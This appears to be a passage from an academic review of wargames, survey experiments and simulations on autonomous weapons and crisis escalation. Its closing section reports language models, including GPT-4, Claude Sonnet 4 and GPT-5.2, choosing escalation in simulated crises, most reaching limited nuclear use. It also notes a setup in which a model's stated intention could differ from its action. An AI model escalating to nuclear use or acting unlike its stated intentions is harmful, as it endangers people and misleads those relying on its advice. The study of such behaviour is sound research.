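Wargame studies tend to have small samples because few officers can spare an afternoon to play. Lin-Greenberg (2022) would ideally have run hundreds of games for *Wargame of Drones* but managed seven. Counting each player separately would overstate the evidence, since four officers who have argued over a plan for half an hour do not reach independent conclusions. *Wargame of Drones* therefore counts each team as a single observation.

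Organisers also have to decide whether a person should play the adversary. At George Mason University in December 2023, a human team and a generative AI system each handled a Taiwan crisis adapted from a Stanford game. Staff members played China and responded to the two separately, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). After China's first replies, the team and the AI faced slightly different crises, so later differences in their decisions could reflect those replies as much as their own judgement. With a script, every team faces the same adversary, but the game can't show whether a real opponent would have backed down.

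Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and compressed time may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis, but he thinks most take the games seriously because they may one day face a similar situation. Because the organisers choose the crisis, a game can show how experienced people would plausibly act in it, but not how often such a crisis would occur.

### When an AI system fires by mistake

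Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution built a game around an autonomous weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 players in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) is evidently the same game, and its archive record dates it to between August 2023 and November 2024.

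The scenario begins in May 2026, when the United States promises Taiwan up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers, along with advanced missiles that would make an invasion much less likely to succeed. In June China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for a landing, and the United States sends the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* and its escorts towards the Taiwan Strait. Chinese coast guard ships order the group to leave. Boats of China's maritime militia, fishing crews that the state organises to press its claims at sea, make dangerous manoeuvres close to the warships. When a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the militia crowd it and fire light weapons at an American helicopter bringing extra security personnel. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

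The players take the roles of deputies to the president's top security officials and must recommend rules of engagement. The carrier group has a new AI defence system that links the weapons of all its ships. It has passed its tests, but no one has used it in a crisis. The system can leave the decision to fire to a person or operate fully autonomously. Full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because it engages targets faster. The sailors are overworked, and their existing defences can't respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats, so the players have a strong reason to switch the system on. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalation with China.

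The organisers randomly varied what each team read about the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In tests, the system had assessed threats correctly either 95 to 99 percent or 70 to 85 percent of the time. Either the crew had trained thoroughly on it, or most had received only basic computer-based instruction. Each team then chose any number of seven orders, which Lamparth and colleagues later labelled aggressive or de-escalatory.

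| Order | Label |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group | Aggressive |
| The AI chooses targets and fires | Aggressive |
| The AI chooses targets and a person decides whether to fire | Aggressive |
| A person chooses targets and decides whether to fire | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | De-escalatory |
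| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

Three days and hundreds of incidents later, a destroyer connected to the AI system fires on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. The dead fishermen become heroes in China, where social media users urge the government to punish the United States. The organisers now vary China's posture. In one version, Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and Beijing moves to control the island's airspace and the seas around it. In the other, Beijing condemns the shooting, calls for calm and announces military exercises, while its boats move away from the carrier group. The teams choose again, this time from a list that runs from diplomacy and sanctions to cyber operations and invasion.

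China's posture had a detectable effect on the human teams, but the accuracy of the AI system and the training of its crew did not. At face value, this means that officials deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon barely care whether it misjudges one threat in five or one in thirty.

It would be alarming if accuracy made no difference to officials, but 48 teams are too few to establish that. With 24 teams in each group, an experiment would usually detect a rise from 50 to 85 percent in the share of teams that chose a particular order, but it would miss a rise from 50 to 70 percent more often than not. Accuracy could therefore matter a good deal to officials even if this game showed no effect.

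The players may also have had good reasons to treat the two versions alike. Suppose the system had to judge 300 approaching boats and aircraft. At 95 to 99 percent accuracy it would get 3 to 15 of them wrong, and at 70 to 85 percent it would get 45 to 90 wrong. An official who believes one mistaken attack could start a war may find both error rates unacceptable. A team that leaves the final decision to a person, and trusts that person to catch the errors, also has less reason to worry about the system's accuracy.

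The effect of China's posture is easier to believe but not surprising, because the two versions differ in what China does as well as in what it wants. Almost any team would respond differently to a developing blockade than to a call for calm. The calmer briefing is also somewhat muddled, since it describes Chinese maritime forces as still operating close to the carrier group but reports a few lines later that the militia and coast guard have withdrawn.

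Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams behaved consistently. The probability that a team acted aggressively in the second move was 0.94 (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1) if its first move was aggressive and 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78) if its first move was de-escalatory. The most likely explanation is that hawkish teams remained hawkish. The organisers did not assign the first decision at random, so the difference does not show that one aggressive decision leads to another.

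The labels make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. A team that ordered its officers to choose every target themselves and to hold fire unless fired upon selected one aggressive option and one de-escalatory option, although together these orders describe ordinary self-defence. In the second move, every option except diplomacy and economic incentives counts as aggressive, including collecting foreign intelligence and military action to preserve the status quo. The results therefore do not show that two-thirds of the cautious teams wanted a fight after the misfire. Lamparth and colleagues call their classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players, including language models that played the same game.

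The misfire happens whatever a team recommends. Even if the players advise holding fire at all costs, the president activates the system. All 48 teams therefore face the same disaster, which lets researchers compare their responses, but the game provides no evidence on whether autonomy makes a misfire more likely or whether a human in the loop would have prevented it. The ranking of the president's priorities is also fixed, with American lives first and escalation last. This may have pushed players towards force, but the effect can't be tested because every human team received the same ranking.

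### Americans playing China

In later sessions, players took the other side of the crisis. Keating (2026) describes one he joined in Washington in autumn 2025 in his Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players acted as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the country's armed forces, and advised Xi Jinping on whether to activate a similar AI system on Chinese ships. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

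Keating's group switched on the weapon system but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing US personnel. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Donald Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. Every group in the session kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis worsened.

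Keating says his group's cautious approach was not cautious enough. But if the misfire was scripted, as it was in the American version, no choice of setting could have prevented it. The session does show that players who were under considerable pressure, and had been assured the system was reliable, still refused to let it fire on its own. Keating reports on only one session, and Hoover does not appear to have published results from the China-side games.

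The people playing Chinese generals were congressional-style staffers and China specialists from Washington. Their play can't show how Chinese officers would react to a machine that had killed Chinese fishermen, even if they know Chinese strategy well. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample also leans towards an American perspective, despite including players of many nationalities. This limitation is especially serious for studying inadvertent escalation, because Americans playing both sides are likely to understand each other better than real governments would.

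In another game, a tabletop exercise reported by Breaking Defense, CNAS and the Hoover Institution asked experts how uncrewed aircraft and vessels could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. Existing rules for ships and aircraft are ambiguous or do not fit craft without crews. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to join or broke its promises. Their reasoning is plausible for accidents, since one careful craft can avoid some collisions by itself. The rules would offer less protection against a Chinese militia that deliberately gets in the way.

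### When the adversary shoots down a machine

In the Stanford game a machine kills people, whereas Lin-Greenberg's experiment began with an attack on an aircraft that might or might not have had people in it. He ran the experiment at Harvard University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 with 28 players who had military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations. He divided them at random into seven teams of three to five people and gave each team 30 minutes.

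The scenario involves two invented states in Central Asia. Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with Katunia, an autocracy that backs attacks on Dakastan. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator, a remotely piloted drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four died. Every team had to write a plan for a senior commander.

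All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. Seven games are too few for most statistical methods, but this pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had read about a dead crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

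The teams' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about burying the survivors and sending Katunia a bill. The consensus on one team was "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several players worried that doing nothing would invite Katunia to shoot at crewed aircraft next. Lin-Greenberg had expected less concern about appearing weak. One team proposed a complaint at the United Nations, a threat of sanctions and fighter escorts for future drones. Another planned a show of force near the border.

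The teams that had lost a crew were angrier, but they also tried to limit the damage. On one team, an Air Force cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position and wait. An aviator insisted on a strike, and an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers or a command centre. They agreed to attack a single missile launcher from an aircraft that would stay in Dakastan's airspace. Another team chose to bomb aircraft hangars because that would probably kill fewer people. Two of the three teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, which also risked escalation.

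The crewed Liberty also costs more than the uncrewed Predator, at about $17 million compared with just over $4 million. Teams that lost a Liberty never discussed the money, which suggests that the deaths explain why teams responded differently to the two losses. President Trump similarly cited the fact that no one was aboard as a reason for restraint after Iran shot down a far more expensive American drone in 2019. To separate the effect of a death from that of having a crew, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar case. Some read that the pilot of a crewed aircraft had died, others that he had been captured or rescued. The officers wanted milder retaliation for a drone than for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had survived.

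Decisions made by a planning team at an air base can affect a crisis, though the team does not decide whether a country goes to war. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy then had to decide whether to bomb the missile sites, and he chose to wait. Lin-Greenberg gives this as one reason to study military planners, though he accepts that elected leaders may pay more attention to public opinion than planners do.

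The experiment supports the idea that governments feel less need to retaliate for the loss of a machine, but it measures only what happens after a shootdown. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may also be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect little retaliation. Both effects that theorists predicted therefore appear in the games, but the games cannot show whether the milder retaliation outweighs the extra shootdowns. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if attacks continue, and sooner in states with few drones.

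The Predator in this scenario was unarmed and flown by a pilot on the ground, not autonomous. An autonomous aircraft has no crew to lose either, which should reduce anger in much the same way. But the players also held back because they saw the Predator as old and disposable. When one team discussed the wreckage, an officer noted that they could send in special forces or bomb the crash site if the aircraft were extremely sensitive. An autonomous drone carries software that its owner would badly want to keep from China or Russia, so losing one could provoke the kind of recovery operation these teams rejected. The scenario also leaves out the case where the drone has just killed someone by mistake. The state that shot it down would then have its own dead to respond to, and the drone's owner might need that state to show restraint.

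Katunia is also a much less dangerous opponent than a nuclear power. Officers who would bomb one of its missile launchers might hesitate to bomb one in Fujian, whether or not the Chinese had killed an American crew. The difference between responses to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft could then be smaller than in the experiment, because fear of nuclear war would restrain both.

### Autonomy as a signal

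RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame on AI and deterrence for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study led by Yuna Wong. Players put their weapons on different autonomous settings to show resolve during the conflict. This resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, and as in that game, a real adversary might not believe the signal.

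The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the RAND game. This is the most direct support from human players for the theory that machines could act too fast for the people in charge. The game was exploratory, and no comparison group played the same crisis at a slower pace. It shows that experienced people can imagine this kind of escalation and fall into it, but a single game cannot establish how much of the escalation was due to speed.

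RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an adversary better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The first conclusion fits Leys's worry that robotic sentries would not reassure South Korea, and the second counts against it. Both can be true if the players judged commitment by the forces an ally continues to station in the region, while an adversary thinks mainly about whether killing Americans would bring the United States into the war. RAND's researchers expect machines to be particularly bad at recognizing signals of de-escalation. If a commander pulls his ships back, software designed to find threats may not recognize this as a gesture of goodwill.

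### Not knowing what a rival has automated

In its 2023 games, CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, represented Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Its ally Orange State was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had integrated AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how extensive they were. Purple followed a script that made it escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

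Opening moves were similar overall, with most players combining several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest available signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they trusted Purple's systems to detect weak signals. Players who did not know about the AI preferred stronger moves that would test how Purple reacted.

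In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base, killing about 20 Orange troops and four Green military advisers. The players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, to slow the crisis down. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often stand beside civilian power and telecommunications equipment. The other group preferred to destroy weapons because they could not tell what an attack on the software would achieve. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices of target, so the players' discussions are more informative here than the counts of their choices.

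The study's only statistically significant difference appeared in the third round, after Purple had bombed Green's airfields and early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional attack, hoping to persuade Purple to stop. This difference qualifies the result that beliefs about a rival's technology had no effect on strategy. It also gives some support to Johnson's argument that uncertainty about AI contributes to escalation, at least once a war has begun.

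Both the difference and the many results that showed none call for caution. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent. The players also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole room. Counting the 29 players as separate observations therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it would if CSIS counted teams, as Lin-Greenberg does. The organisers varied what players knew about Purple's AI but never compared a rival that had AI with one that had none, so the lack of a difference in the early rounds cannot show that AI leaves crises unchanged.

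The International Crisis Wargame, a much larger experiment with 580 players, examined threats to nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reported the results in 2023. Some teams learned that their own command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some learned that they could attack the adversary's. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but some considered predelegation or automation so that they could still respond if leaders' orders failed to get through.

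This is close to what Horowitz would predict for a state that doubts its second-strike capability. It creates a risk of accidental nuclear use later in the crisis, by an officer or machine acting on authority that leaders delegated earlier. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer were more worried about the teams that could attack the other side's command system. Confidence in that advantage encouraged those teams to attack the adversary's nuclear forces. A government may therefore be more dangerous when it believes its technology is better than the adversary's than when it fears its technology is worse.

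The game involved cyber weapons rather than drones or autonomous missiles, but its lesson about predelegation should also apply to other threats against command systems. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces has the same reason to give orders in advance, whether it fears hacking, jamming or a missile strike on its command centre.

### Losing a war over Taiwan

The games described so far mostly stop before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024), a CSIS report, goes further, using 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to examine what would push either side towards nuclear use. The extent of US strikes on the Chinese mainland varied between runs, but the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

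Political scientists call the resulting temptation gambling for resurrection. A leader who expects defeat to cost him everything may take a terrible risk for a small chance of rescue. Let *D* be the value to him of accepting defeat, *W* the value of a nuclear gamble that works and *C* the value of one that ends in catastrophe. If he puts the chance of success at *r*, the gamble looks better when

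*rW* + (1 − *r*)*C* > *D*, that is, when *r* > (*D* − *C*) / (*W* − *C*).

Suppose a leader facing defeat values rescue at 0, catastrophe (*C*) at −100 and defeat (*D*) at −90. He gambles if he thinks the chance of success is above 10 percent. If the United States threatens even worse retaliation, lowering *C* to −120, the threshold rises to 25 percent. If diplomats instead offer him a way to end the war and stay in power, raising *D* to −40, the threshold rises from 10 to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why threats do little to deter a leader who already regards defeat as almost the worst possible outcome, and why Cancian found American diplomacy much more important than nuclear threats in dissuading China's players.

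Attacking targets at sea instead of inland may not prevent nuclear escalation. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a 2023 CSIS report on an earlier series of 24 games, advised American planners not to count on permission to strike the mainland, because a president might refuse it for fear of nuclear escalation. But an invasion of Taiwan depends on ships, so a president could confine autonomous weapons to the Taiwan Strait, avoid every air base and missile unit in China, and still cause the defeat that put China's players under the most pressure to use nuclear weapons.

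## Survey experiments with politicians, officials and the public

A survey takes each person only a few minutes, so researchers can question hundreds of people and detect effects that they could not detect with a few dozen wargame teams. Respondents do not debate with colleagues or plan a second move, so their answers are closer to first reactions than to a planning team's advice.

### How a vignette experiment works

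In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads a short story about a crisis (the vignette) and answers questions about it. As in an experimental wargame, the researchers randomly vary one detail and keep the rest of the story the same, so they can attribute differences in the answers to that detail.

Researchers can show each respondent one version of a scenario or several. If they show several, they can compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. This takes fewer respondents because differences between hawks and doves no longer add noise to the comparison. But respondents can then see what has changed and may guess what the researchers expect.

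These experiments are much better at measuring the effect of changing one detail in a scenario than at measuring how many people would support a war. The overall level of support depends on the rest of the scenario, such as who attacked whom.

### A nuclear threat that a machine controls

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the theory that leaders can make a threat more believable by having a machine carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

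In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support crossing the line.

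Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of British citizens and one sample of members of parliament (MPs). The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the threat Putin controlled. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
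|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher (*p* < .001) | Lower (*p* < .05) | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | 9 points lower (*p* ≈ .02) | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first sample, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the non-automated threat. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about five points either way. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stressing that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Each MP read both threats in this milder wording, in random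 order.

Nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people. With a *p*-value of .02, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives more reason for caution. Respondents read a vaguer warning, in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, before they read either nuclear threat. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, the MPs averaged 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the threat that Putin controlled and 3.0 after the automated one.

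By that measure, automation accounts for about a third of the total change, and the explicit mention of nuclear weapons accounts for the rest. But if one counts only the MPs who supported crossing the line, support fell by 13.3 points, and automation accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The sample is too small to show which measure is better.

The MPs' answers also fit the theory poorly. Automation is supposed to work by making the threat more believable, yet the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, with which nobody can bargain, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be an easier excuse for retreat. Both explanations are plausible, but the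 survey tested neither. The first also requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who weighed outcomes by their probability would respond to a 39 percent risk in the same way however unsure the estimate was.

The 39 percent figure is also odd because, in the story, a computer will launch automatically and intelligence agencies have confirmed that it is on. An MP who took this literally would have answered close to 100 percent. Many MPs must have assumed that the system would fail, that Putin would override it or that he was bluffing.

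In a real crisis the doubts would be greater, because intelligence agencies could rarely be so certain about secret software. Suppose a citizen in the first sample had thought there was only a 30 percent chance that the system was on. If the effect shrank in proportion, automation would have raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 4 percentage points instead of 12. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a doubtful claim could add some credibility, but they did not test this by varying the level of doubt.

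Automation also had fewer drawbacks for Russia than the researchers had expected. Compared with a nuclear threat that Putin controlled, an automated one did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. These attitudes were already strong after any explicit nuclear threat, so they had little room to grow. A government might therefore see a possible advantage in using such a system in a crisis and few added political drawbacks, even though the system would increase the danger of accidental nuclear war.

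### From nuclear threats to conventional weapons

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make conventional threats more credible, but leave the question to later research. The effect may carry over, though it would probably be smaller. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal, and a machine might remove that doubt. A human commander's threat to sink ships that cross a blockade line is easier to believe. If the adversary already thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the commander will fire, automation can add at most 20 percentage points.

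The stakes are also lower with a conventional system. If the MPs gave way to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe, the possible loss of a patrol boat would put much less pressure on them. But a leader's claim to have switched on a conventional system might be easier to believe, since warships have carried automatic guns for decades and the leader risks less by using one.

The experiment is most relevant to weapons that guard an announced line. Many autonomous weapons in a crisis would patrol or search for targets without public warning of when they would fire. The results are of little help in predicting how a government would react to those weapons.

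### When a rival's machine kills by mistake

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. If a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts considered retaliation more justified when the weapon used AI than when the accident involved only human operators.

This counts against Leys's suggestion that a malfunction can calm a crisis because there is no one to blame. The experts may have blamed the rival government for fielding the weapon. They may also have reasoned that a faulty program could repeat its mistake on every ship that carries it, whereas a careless operator is only one person. In either case, a government that blamed the software might make its position worse.

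In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, officers retaliated less when they lost a drone than when they lost a crew. Autonomy may therefore weaken the response when a machine is destroyed but strengthen it when a machine kills people. If a Chinese vessel sinks an American drone boat, Washington may settle for a protest. If the drone boat mistakenly sinks a crewed Chinese vessel, Beijing may be angrier than if an American sailor had fired. Patrols by machines would then be safest where they mostly meet other machines, and most dangerous among crewed warships and fishing boats. However, the experts were American, so we can only guess that Chinese officials would react the same way.

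Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In a crisis, this caution would help if a warning was false but could do harm if it was true. This finding seems to conflict with automation bias, but people usually develop that bias after watching a machine work well for a long time, and the experts were reading about a system they had never used. The study appeared in October 2022, just before chatbots became widespread, and officials who now use AI every day may trust its analysis more.

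### Why polls and experiments disagree about public support

Polls generally find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. About 55 percent of Americans did in a 2013 survey, and about 61 percent of respondents did in international polls that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite these figures but point out that such polls give little context and may partly reflect a dislike of war in general.

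In their own experiment, in June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone that a person flies remotely or one that chooses its own target. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents and asked respondents which drone they preferred.

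When the story gave no figures for the risk of a mistake, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The odds ratios in the paper imply that this share rose to about 13 percent when the two drones were equally likely to make a mistake, and to roughly 60 percent when the remotely piloted drone was modestly more likely to make one. Giving the autonomous drone a much larger advantage did not significantly change the share further, and about a third of respondents still preferred the remotely piloted drone.

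Part of the explanation is that people who are given no error rates assume their own. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remotely piloted one. Answers to a poll about "killer robots" in general therefore partly reflect a belief that such weapons are less accurate. But people who thought the two drones equally accurate still tended to prefer the human pilot, and some wrote that a decision to kill should be made by someone capable of compassion.

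Accountability affected support for these weapons less than their opponents might expect. In another survey, 57 percent of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone. Yet telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the drone. Respondents who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many still chose it when it was more accurate.

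Participants in this experiment had to choose one of two drones, whereas a poll would let them say they oppose all drone strikes. The 60 percent who chose the autonomous drone therefore did not necessarily approve of autonomous weapons, or even of the strike.

Accuracy had no detectable effect on the experienced players in the Stanford wargame. This difference from the survey may be due more to design than to expertise. The survey had about 200 people in each group, while the game had about 24 teams. The survey also gave error rates for both the machine and a human operator, and an official choosing between them needs both. The players learned how often the AI system was right but had no comparable figure for the sailors who would otherwise do the job.

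Earlier experiments might also have overstated support for autonomous weapons because the targets were terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, and information about the risk of misidentification affected support similarly in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Sensitivity to errors is therefore not limited to Americans or to counterterrorism, though an aggressive state is still a less dangerous opponent than one that might respond with nuclear weapons.

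### Principles and exceptions in nine countries

People can reject autonomous weapons in principle and still accept a particular one. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". They also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers for five of the countries on scales from 1 to 7.

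| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Acceptance of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The words "defence system" and "enemy units" probably raised its ratings, since they suggest protection and military targets, with no civilians nearby. The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents rated none of the six uses for that reason, compared with 6.6 percent in China. Across the survey, people who gave no ratings tended to be more opposed to lethal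 autonomy, so the published averages probably overstate acceptance.

The survey can show which attitudes go together but not which causes which, because it was not an experiment. A belief that AI benefits society predicted acceptance of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted rejection. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect its rivals to use it. If so, warnings about military AI could increase public demand for it, which would worsen the security dilemma Johnson describes.

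### What the answers reveal about leaders in a crisis

Politicians often react to a change in a scenario much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments, in which the effects on elites and the public were almost always in the same direction and were similar in size in almost 90 percent of cases. But their own study gives a reason not to rely on this pattern, because automation raised the public's estimate of nuclear use by 12 points and the MPs' by less than one. Part of that gap could be because the MPs read milder wording.

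MPs would not run the crisis either. A British prime minister can order military action without a vote, drawing on advisers and secret intelligence that no survey can supply. Parliament can still influence the decision when there is time to consult it. In August 2013 the House of Commons rejected air strikes on Syria by 13 votes, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. A nine-point shift across all 650 MPs would be nearly 60 people, enough to reverse a vote that close. After an invasion of Estonia, though, NATO might have to act before Parliament could vote.

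Politicians may also tell a pollster something different from what they tell an adversary. Weeks after the MPs' survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. A leader has good reason to say this even if the threats worry him, because admitting that they work would invite more of them. An anonymous survey reduces the pressure to appear firm, but respondents also know that backing down in a hypothetical scenario does Estonia no harm.

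The experts' reaction to a machine's mistake is probably the most useful of these results for understanding a crisis, because experts advise leaders and would have to respond within hours. Public opinion is likely to matter more before a crisis, when a government decides whether to field autonomous weapons, and it would matter again once news of a mistake spread. A government might win support by promising that its weapons make fewer errors than people do, then quickly lose it if one of those weapons sank a ferry by mistake.

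## Simulations in which language models play the leaders

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, play a president or adviser in an invented crisis. The software inside an autonomous weapon recognises vehicles or radars in sensor data and is not used to judge whether a government should go to war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the same distinction and warns that the debate over autonomous weapons may draw attention away from models that advise on the use of force.

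These simulations therefore concern autonomous weapons only when a model has to authorise their use or advise on it, as in the Stanford and Hoover game about a carrier group's AI defence system. Most of the others concern war or nuclear weapons in general. They are still relevant because officials may consult such models in a crisis, including about which weapons to release.

### Early results and the comparison with people

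Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started much of this research in 2024 with a game in which a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models Rivera's team tested escalated. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the later stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer.

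Lamparth and colleagues had three models play the Stanford and Hoover game and compared them with the 48 human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to let the AI system fire automatically, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to use it only for choosing targets.

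The models' decisions did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". A model whose decisions vary so little with the player's character is a poor substitute for a particular leader, even if its average choices resemble those of humans. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of what current models would authorise.

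### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

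The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numbers that the simulation used to score them. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels in its 14 appearances. A game between a model and itself counts as two appearances.

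| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
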